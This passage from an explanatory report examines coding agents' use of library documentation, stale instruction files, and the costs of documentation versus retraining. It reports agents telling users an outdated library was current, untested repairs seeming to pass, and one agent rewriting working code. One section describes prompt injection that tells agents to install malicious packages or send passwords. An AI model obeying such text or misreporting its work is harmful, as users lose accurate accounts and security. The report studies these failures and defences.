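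Gao and Chen also looked for signs that agents check their work against the documentation they read. They found no case of an agent running a test or a build immediately after reading documentation. Within three events of consulting documentation, agents ran a test 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent elsewhere in the same sessions. Agents may compare code with documentation in their reasoning, which the method cannot detect, or rely on the project's tests later.

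### Requests to a documentation site

*Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (Borysenko, 2026) records how agents fetch web pages. Borysenko, who works at Cisco, built a small public documentation site, gave its address to nine coding agents and six chat assistants, and told them to get the developer documentation there. Borysenko ran three trials of each tool in February and March 2026.

Each agent's number of requests was the same in all three trials. Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and three others made one. Cursor and Antigravity made two, the first only to probe the page before fetching it. Junie made three, for several pages, and Cline made four, some of them to find a machine-readable description of the API. None of the 15 tools requested the site's llms.txt file. Redocly also found that models do not read it unprompted.

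An agent that fetches a single page gets the documentation for whichever library version that address serves. If the address leads to the newest release, an agent working on an older project needs another request to find the right documentation. Only Aider and OpenCode opened the page in a full browser. The other seven agents would miss any text that a page generates with JavaScript, so some pages may reach them nearly empty.

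The agents had instructions to fetch the page, so the test doesn't measure how often they would look for documentation on their own. Website logs are a poor way to find out, because most of the agents in the test identified themselves only as a general-purpose program, such as curl, or as an ordinary browser. A site owner who searches the log for product names would miss them.

Fetching many pages doesn't guarantee a current answer. In a test by the analyst firm AIMultiple, the coding agent Cline opened two dozen real documentation pages and still reported a version that had already been replaced.

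### Agents that install old versions

Models without tools tend to name old library versions from memory, but agents can usually avoid this by running an installation command that fetches the latest release. *Coding Agents Keep Installing the Old Version of Your Library*, published in November 2026 by Valentina Koniukhova under the name yahhi, describes cases where this is not enough. The test covered 20 libraries that had changed that year, most of them with a new major version, a new name or a removed API. In 433 graded runs, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini were asked to do tasks such as upgrading a project to "the current version", and the prompts did not point to the documentation.

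For 11 of the libraries, an agent could easily end up with the wrong version, for example because the package registry still labeled the old package "latest". Agents finished with the current version in 32 of 66 runs. They succeeded in all six runs for Video.js but in none for Hedera, whose developers had moved the library to a package with a different name. Usually the code ran on the old version, and the agent told the user it was current.

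This evidence comes from one practitioner's post, which is marked as AI-assisted, and each agent had only two runs per library. The success rate of about half covers only the 11 libraries where a mistake was possible. It does not apply to installations in general, because for the other nine libraries the registry installed the new version anyway.

### Whether reading documentation causes success

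Logs can show that agents that read documentation solve more tasks, but usually not that reading it was the reason. Suppose one agent solves 90% of its tasks and often looks things up, while another solves 30% and rarely does. In their combined logs, lookups would correlate with success even if the documentation never helped. If agents read documentation mainly for difficult tasks, lookups can instead correlate with failure, even when they help.

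In *Ask in Russian, and Coding Agents Upgrade Your Library Less Than Half as Often*, a follow-up to the library test, yahhi had four agents upgrade the Hedera library in 80 runs without help. The agents found the new package in 13 of the 15 runs in which they searched the web and in 7 of the other 65. Searching probably helped, since the announcement on the web mentioned the move and the package registry didn't. But each agent decided whether to search, so some of the difference may come from better agents searching more.

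Agents searched at different rates when the same request was written in a different language. Upgrades were less than half as common when the request was in Russian, and because the experimenter chose the language, this difference is an effect of the language. The effect may not come entirely from searching, because a model may also plan or write code differently in response to a Russian request.

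In ordinary sessions, the evidence is weaker still. Gao and Chen found that the odds of an agent editing code soon after consulting documentation were about a third higher once they adjusted for the stage of the work and other factors, but they found no association without the adjustment. Agents resolved 7 of 11 failures when they read documentation first, and 39 of 159 when they read code first. Gao and Chen say that the uncertainty ranges overlap, but the ranges they give for these two rates do not (35 to 85 percent and 18 to 32 percent). The comparison is still unreliable, because the outcome was visible for only 11 of the 109 failures after which an agent turned to documentation.

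Transcripts also don't record lookups that an agent should have made but didn't, such as opening the skill that agents often left unused in Vercel's test. When an agent writes a correct call without reading anything, the transcript doesn't show whether it remembered the call or guessed it.

### Instruction files that contradict the code

An experiment can settle the question of cause because the researcher controls what the agent receives. Two recent experiments tested the effect of outdated instruction files this way. Instruction files have become very common, and many receive little maintenance. Sharma (2026), in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, counted about 70 times as many AGENTS.md files on GitHub in November 2026 as in August 2025. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which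 developers had never changed 73.8 percent of instruction files after adding them.

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code followed another. For example, a file might specify print for reporting progress when the code used Python's logging module. They had Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, add a feature to each project. Each feature required four or five choices between conventions. Each agent worked on every project four times, twice with the project unchanged and twice with an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file, for 320 runs in total. The extra sentence was an instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" where the instructions and code disagreed, and to report each inconsistency.

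| Result | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the stale file, without the sentence | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Choices that followed the code, without the sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Choices that followed the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict, without the sentence | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, without the sentence | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

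Without the sentence, the two agents followed the stale file in 90.1 percent of choices. Claude Code nearly always noticed the conflict but still followed the file. Codex CLI sometimes changed working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20 runs. With the sentence, the agents followed the code in 91.4 percent of choices, neither rewrote existing code, and all tests passed.

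Xu and Wu attribute this to the way agents receive the two sources. The agent's program puts the instruction file in the prompt as an instruction, but the code arrives as tool output when the agent opens a file. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output, so that text hidden in a file or web page cannot take control of an agent. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the added sentence told the agents to do exactly what the experiment measured and might have worked for that reason alone. Delivering the same stale line as tool output would have tested the explanation more directly.

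### Outdated paths and commands

An outdated convention still produces code that runs, but an outdated path or command leads to an error. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three real cases from open-source projects: a command for running tests, the location of a file, and a procedure for adding a component. Each instruction had been correct until the developers moved the code. The researchers created 22 tasks, each with a small bug, and had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix them with the instruction left stale, corrected or removed. They analyzed 732 runs. The table shows how many runs used the old path:

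| Instruction | Stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| File location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The stale location did no harm in the last row, probably because none of those tasks required the file. When the procedure was missing, some agents guessed the old folder from the structure of the code.

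The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whatever the instruction file contained. The stale test command mostly made them do extra work, but it also made untested repairs appear to pass. It pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests. The agents had passed its output through a second program to shorten it, and the system reported success because that program finished normally. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, the first check of the repair tested nothing. Sonnet needed about 7.8 tool calls per run with the stale command, compared with 5.8 with the corrected one. Removing the command did not reduce the number of calls, since Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests.

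In 130 of the 133 runs that used a stale path, the agent found the current one, typically within two calls. But agents mentioned the problem in only 21 final reports and suggested correcting the instruction in none. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The agents' only task was to fix a bug, so they might well have repaired the file if asked. Agents do edit such files in other work; Gao and Chen found that they changed AGENTS.md in 692 of about 33,000 code contributions.

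Agents mentioned the instruction file before using the stale path in only 2 of the 133 runs. Someone reading the other transcripts could not have told where the wrong path came from. Mehtiyev and colleagues knew because they had varied the instruction themselves.

### From project instructions to library documentation

Both experiments tested a project's own instructions rather than library documentation, so they apply most directly to instruction files that include claims about a library. Xu and Wu found a real example at Supabase, a database company. For 13 days after developers moved a program to version 19 of the React library, a skill file still listed version 18 and included an instruction for agents to skip the newer patterns. An AGENTS.md file that recommends torch.lstsq would presumably mislead an agent in the same way.

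If Xu and Wu's explanation is right, a stale page should influence an agent less than a stale instruction file, because the pages an agent fetches arrive as tool output. But Xu and Wu note that agents do act on tool output when no instruction covers the matter, and few projects have instructions for calling a particular function. An outdated page could therefore still mislead an agent, especially if the model has no knowledge of its own about the function.

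The agent will probably recover within a few calls if the outdated function fails, as agents did with the missing folder, but probably not if the function still runs.

The extra sentence that worked well for Xu and Wu could do harm during a library upgrade, because the existing code is full of old calls. Brown (2026), in *Your Agent Trusts a Stale CLAUDE.md Over Your Code*, raises the same objection for a project that is partway through changing a convention, when the instruction file is right and most of the code is out of date. Xu and Wu did not test this situation. Brown, whose company sells a tool for recording such decisions, suggests adding a line that gives the file precedence over the code on that one point until the change is complete.

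### Errors and hostile text in third-party documents

Documents from outside a project can be wrong even when they are recent. The company Dosu saved notes from its agents' coding sessions for other agents to use. When it checked the notes, it found incorrect paths and a claim that the cited source did not support (Dolezal, 2026, *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory*). Any service that summarizes or reorganizes a library's documentation can introduce similar errors, for instance by mixing passages from two versions.

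A document can also contain instructions written to manipulate the agent, which is called prompt injection. A page about an ordinary function might include an instruction to install a malicious package or send a password to a stranger. Documentation services collect text from many public sources, so an attacker may only need to change one of them. Training models to rank tool output below instructions reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. The protection is weaker if a programmer copies text from an unknown source into AGENTS.md, because the model then receives it as an instruction.

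The usual safeguards address different parts of the problem:

- **Original documentation for the installed version:** This avoids errors by intermediaries. Next.js includes its documentation in the package, and since version 1.27 the Go programming language has had a command that fetches the documentation for an exact package version, as Nesbitt (2026) reports in *This Week in Package Management*.
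- **Approval:** A person decides which outside material an agent may load. The JavaScript package manager pnpm, for example, can make skills from a project's libraries available to agents, but only after the user approves them, according to Nesbitt's October edition of *This Week in Package Management*.
- **Limited permissions:** An agent that works in an isolated environment, without passwords and without free access to the network, can do less damage if it follows a hostile instruction.
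- **Tests and review:** Running the code with the installed version exposes many honest mistakes in the documentation. Hostile code may pass the same tests, so a person still has to read what the agent changed.

A script can check whether the paths mentioned in a project's own instruction files exist. Brown notes that recent versions of Claude Code include a command that looks for missing files and contradictory instructions and proposes corrections. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that agents' programs should flag missing paths automatically and that agents should treat a test run with no tests as a failure, but they evaluated neither measure.

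## What each approach costs compared with full retraining

A team choosing between documentation and training has to compare costs that fall at different times. It pays for a training run once, for the added documentation with every request, and for some new work whenever the library changes.

| Approach | Once | With every request | With every library release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation in the prompt | Writing or generating an index | Added tokens | Replacing the text |
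| Documentation service | Setting up the server and its search | Tool descriptions, lookups, waiting time | Indexing the new documentation |
| Fine-tuning or editing | Examples, a training run, tests | Sometimes a higher price per token | New examples, another run, more tests |
| Continued pretraining | A large collection of text, a longer run, tests | As for fine-tuning | Another run on newer text |
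| Full retraining | Data, experiments, a very large run, tests | Nothing extra | Another new model |

Continued pretraining means training an existing model further on a large body of raw text, such as manuals and source code.

The amounts marked below as calculated combine providers' published prices and a few researchers' estimates of training costs with assumed numbers of tokens and requests. They are rough estimates of actual costs, reliable only to an order of magnitude.

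### The price of a longer prompt

A token is about four characters of English text, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*, so an 8-kilobyte index like the one that worked well for Next.js comes to about 2,000 tokens. In OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the price of input for GPT-6.2 Astra is $8 per million tokens. The index therefore adds

2,000 × $8 / 1,000,000 = $0.016

to each request, or 1.6 cents.

Prompt caching lowers this cost. The provider stores the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins with the same text. The request that stores the text costs a little more than usual, and those that reuse it cost much less. An index suits caching because it stays the same until the next library release. These are prices per million tokens:

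| Model | Ordinary input | Storing in the cache | Reading from the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $10.00 | $0.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $2.50 | $0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $10.00 (calculated) | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $5.00 | $0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.10 |

The input and reading prices for Fable 5.2 come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The storing price is 1.25 times the input price, assuming Anthropic's general rule for storing text for five minutes applies to this model.

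Let t be the number of added tokens, h the share of requests that find the text in the cache, r the price of reading a token from the cache, and w the price of storing one. The average cost per request is

c = t × (h × r + (1 − h) × w)

A coding agent benefits from this more than a person who asks occasional questions, because it calls the model many times during one task. Every call sends the whole conversation again, as Oz points out in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*. If a task takes ten calls in quick succession, the first stores the index and the other nine read it, so h is 0.9. On GPT-6.2 Astra, the average cost of the index is 2,000 × (0.9 × $0.40 + 0.1 × $10) / 1,000,000 = $0.00272 per call. The index therefore adds 2.7 cents to the task instead of 16.

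Someone who sends one request every few hours gets no such discount, because the stored text expires. OpenAI's cheaper option keeps it for 30 minutes, so each request would store the index again at 25% more than the ordinary price.

Here is the calculated cost of the index on GPT-6.2 Astra, counting each call to the model as one request:

| Requests | No caching | Nine in ten from the cache | All from the cache |
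|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $16 | $2.72 | $0.80 |
| 1 million | $16,000 | $2,720 | $800 |
| 1 billion | $16 million | $2.72 million | $800,000 |

For a single programmer, these amounts are a small part of the bill. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session with Claude Opus 5 costs about 70 cents. If that session included ten calls, a cached index would add about two cents, or 3 percent. The cost of the index matters much only to a company that sends many millions of requests.

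### Pages and lookups

If an index contains only file names, the agent also has to open the pages, which adds to the cost. Anthropic estimates that an average web page has 2,500 tokens and a large documentation page 25,000. If a large page enters the conversation at the second of ten calls to GPT-6.2 Astra, storing it costs 25 cents and reading it in the eight later calls costs another 8 cents. The calculated total of 33 cents is about twelve times the cost of the index over the same task.

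The length of the pages therefore matters more than the length of the index. A retrieval program that supplies only the entries for individual functions uses far fewer tokens. Five entries of 300 tokens each, about the highest average length among the libraries Chen and colleagues studied, add up to 1,500 tokens.

Some lookups also carry a fee on top of the token charges. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches. Anthropic charges nothing extra for fetching a page whose address the agent already has. OpenAI also offers search over a customer's own files for $2.50 per 1,000 searches. The first gigabyte of file storage is free, and each additional gigabyte costs $0.10 per day. The text of most libraries' documentation is far smaller than a gigabyte.

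Tool descriptions take up tokens too. Giving Claude Opus 5.5 one or more tools adds 286 tokens of standard instructions. A coding agent already has tools for reading files and running commands, so a documentation service adds only the descriptions of its own tools.

Waiting time is harder to express in money. The model has to write a request before it can receive a page. Claude Opus 5 produces 52.8 tokens per second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, so a request of 100 tokens takes about two seconds. The search, the transfer and the next call to the model add to that. A few lookups hardly matter in an hour-long task, but they would be annoying in a tool that completes code as a programmer types.

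### The price of a small training run

Fine-tuning services mostly charge by the number of tokens the model trains on. Thinking Machines' Tinker service was due to charge $0.44 per million tokens for training Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, from July 17, 2026. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) reports this price and estimates that renting the hardware directly would cost a quarter to half as much for small models. Together AI, a competitor, charged $0.48 or more per million tokens for LoRA on models of up to 16 billion weights (CostBench, *Together AI Fine-tuning Pricing 2026*, 2026).

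Zhang and colleagues used 20,000 examples for the ndonnx library, which gives a rough idea of how many are needed. If each has 1,000 tokens and the model goes through them three times, it trains on 60 million tokens, which costs $26.40 at Tinker's price. A small model could write the examples. Google charges $1.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so generating 20 million tokens would add $30, for a total of about $56, or more if a program discards many of the examples. This estimate uses list prices and assumed quantities, but the computing is cheap even if the real quantities are several times larger.

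The work around the training run probably costs much more than the run itself. Somebody has to choose the functions, check the examples, and test the finished model on the new library and on everything else, since the training can make it worse at other tasks. A week or two of a programmer's time could easily cost $10,000.

Closed models cost more to train, where their developers allow it at all. OpenAI charges $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1, so the same 60 million tokens would cost $1,500. But OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users and marked GPT-4.1 as deprecated. For reinforcement learning, which *ReCode* used, OpenAI charges $100 per hour for o4-mini, according to its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, so a ten-hour run would cost $1,000.

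A fine-tuned model can also cost more to use. OpenAI charges $3 per million input tokens for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, compared with $2 for the original, according to PE Collective's *OpenAI API Pricing* (2026). Let L be the number of tokens in the rest of the prompt. In millionths of a dollar, the input costs

- original model with the index: 2 × (L + 2,000)
- fine-tuned model without the index: 3 × L

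The fine-tuned model is cheaper only when L is below 4,000. This limit stays the same if the whole prompt is cached for both models, because cached input for the fine-tuned model also costs one and a half times as much. A coding agent that has opened a few files is well past the limit, so savings on input would never recover the cost of this training, however many requests the team sent.

Continued pretraining needs more text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so ten billion tokens and a model with eight billion weights require 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars with the formula

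cost = operations / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The cost calculation assumes a chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. It uses plausible ranges of 15 to 35 percent for utilization, the share of that speed a training run achieves, and $1.50 to $3 for the chip's hourly price. With these values, the run costs between about $580 and $2,700. Tinker would charge $4,400 for the same number of tokens, which fits Huynh's estimate of its markup fairly well. Training a model with a hundred times as many weights would cost about a hundred times as much.

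Training a model on a library's raw source code costs little compared with full retraining, but the model's pass rate fell when Zhang and colleagues tried it.

### When training pays for itself

If a changed model no longer needs the index, each request saves the cost of the index's tokens. Let F be the one-off cost of the change and s the saving per request. The break-even point is

N = F / s

A fairer estimate of the saving uses a small model's price, such as that of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Combining the price of GPT-6.2 Astra with the cost of training Qwen3-8B would be misleading, because a team cannot train Astra in this way. Flash-Lite costs $0.25 per million input tokens and $0.025 per million cached tokens, so the index costs $0.0005 per request without caching and $0.00005 with it. Google also charges for cache storage, which CloudZero puts at $1 to $4.50 per million tokens per hour.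 Storing the index all year would therefore cost between $18 and $79. The following calculation leaves out this storage cost.

F is $10,056, which includes $56 for computing and an assumed $10,000 for labor. The break-even point is about 20 million requests without caching and 200 million with it. Counting only computing, it would be about 110,000 requests without caching and 1.1 million with it.

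These results assume that the library doesn't change. If a new version appears every month and the team trains again each time, it pays F twelve times a year. The table gives calculated costs for one year:

| Requests per year | Index, cached | Index, not cached | Training once | Training every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.05 | $0.50 | $10,056 | $120,700 |
| 1 million | $50 | $500 | $10,056 | $120,700 |
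| 1 billion | $50,000 | $500,000 | $10,056 | $120,700 |

At a billion requests, training once would cost about $40,000 less than a cached index, while training every month would cost about $70,000 more. With monthly releases, training breaks even at 2.4 billion requests a year if the index is cached and 240 million if it isn't. Replacing the index each month also takes some work, but a script can produce a list of files, and the library's developers have to write the documentation anyway.

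The break-even point is sensitive to how much text the model no longer has to read. If training also removed the need to read an average web page of 2,500 tokens in every request, the break-even point for a cached prompt would fall from 2.4 billion to about 1.1 billion requests a year. The team could also reduce costs by skipping releases that change little or automating much of the work.

A larger uncertainty is whether the trained model can work without documentation. In the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, combining training with exact specifications gave the best results. A team that trains a model and keeps the documentation in its prompt saves no tokens, so it can recover the cost of training only through better code, for example code that programmers spend less time correcting. At $50 an hour, one hour of saved work is worth as much as a million cached copies of the index at the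 small model's price.

### The price of a new model

Full training costs several orders of magnitude more. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks spending on AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million. It assumed that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and it reached the same total using either the chips' rental price, about $2 an hour, or the depreciation of purchased chips plus the cost of electricity. Both calculations rely on vague public statements from xAI about the amount of computing, so their agreement does not make that amount any more certain.

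The estimate covers hardware and power but not salaries, data or earlier experiments. Denain and Wu found that the final training runs of released models made up only a small part of what three companies spent on computing for research and development:

| Company | Research and development computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
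| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies' spending totals are more certain than the shares spent on final runs, because Denain and Wu had to estimate what those runs cost. If the same range applied to xAI, the computing behind Grok 4 would have cost between $2 billion and $5 billion. A developer who only wanted newer library knowledge could repeat a known recipe on more recent data and skip most of the experiments, so the cost of the final run is a better guide to what that update would cost.

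Grok 4 dates from 2025, and how much more a leading model costs now is unclear. An older Epoch AI study found that the cost of final training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 per year. At that rate, the cost would have risen about eighteenfold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 2026. But Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, using Epoch AI's more recent data, finds a roughly tenfold rise, to hundreds of millions of dollars. The data covers only some models, so it may well miss the most expensive recent runs.

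Companies' total spending has grown. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, according to reporting by The Information that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI treats that figure as covering research as well as final training runs. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though this figure presumably includes running the models for customers.

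At GPT-6.2 Astra's price for cached text, $490 million would cover including the 2,000-token index in about 610 billion requests, so nobody would spend that much just to save the tokens of one index. A new model would replace the documentation of many libraries at once, which makes the expense easier to justify, but all of those libraries would keep changing.

Developers train new models for reasons other than updating library knowledge, such as better reasoning and competition with one another, so including recent library knowledge adds little to the cost. Suppose, for illustration, that text about new library versions makes up 0.1 percent of the training data. Its proportional share of a $490 million run is $490,000, paid once for all of the model's users. The added cost would be small even at several times that share.

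### Why a new model is already behind

No amount of spending can make a model completely current, because the developer has to stop collecting most data before training can finish. The developer then has to complete the training run, train the model further on instructions and tasks, test its safety and prepare it for release. Denain and Wu note that companies use the computing power for a model several months before its release, and their own estimates allow for a gap of one quarter.

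A newly released model can already be months out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as April 30, 2026, and Forkast dates its release to September 3, 126 days later. Claude Fable 5.1 has a reliable cutoff of June and was released on September 1, a gap of about two months.

A released model's knowledge gets older until the next model replaces it. If each model is released D months after its training cutoff, and a model with a newer cutoff appears every P months, the latest model's knowledge is between D and D + P months old. With a delay of four months and a new cutoff every six, it is four to ten months old. PyTorch released a new version about every two months in 2026, so the model would be two to five versions behind. A higher model number doesn't always mean newer knowledge, since Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 have the same cutoff.

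Documentation can be ready on the day of a release, especially if it comes inside the package. Fine-tuning takes longer, because a team first has to find or write examples.

### Who pays

The developer of the model pays for full retraining and recovers the cost through subscriptions and token prices, so every customer contributes, including those who never use the library. The library's maintainers pay nothing, but they have little influence over the result, which depends on how much code other people have written with the library.

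Users pay for the documentation in the prompt with each request. With a subscription, the added tokens count toward the user's usage limits instead, as Oz notes. Maintainers have to write the documentation, often without pay, although they would need most of it for human readers anyway. Creating an index or a skill is extra work, but one person can do it once for all the library's users.

This division gives maintainers little financial reason to keep the text short, because they don't pay for the extra tokens. Vercel's first index was 40 kilobytes, about 8,000 tokens more than the final version. Reading those extra tokens from the cache on GPT-6.2 Astra costs a third of a cent per request, or $3.2 million over a billion requests.

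A documentation service moves the cost of indexing from users to its operator, who builds and updates one search index for many libraries. Users still pay for the tokens that the service returns.

With fine-tuning, the company that wants the change usually pays for everything, including the training examples and the tests after each release. This makes the most sense for a private library, because no outside developer will include it in a training run and the company's own programmers may send enough requests to spread the cost. For a public library, many companies would each pay to teach their models the same functions. A maintainer could publish a set of training examples or a finished LoRA file, but the LoRA file would work with only one model, and both would need replacing as the library changed.
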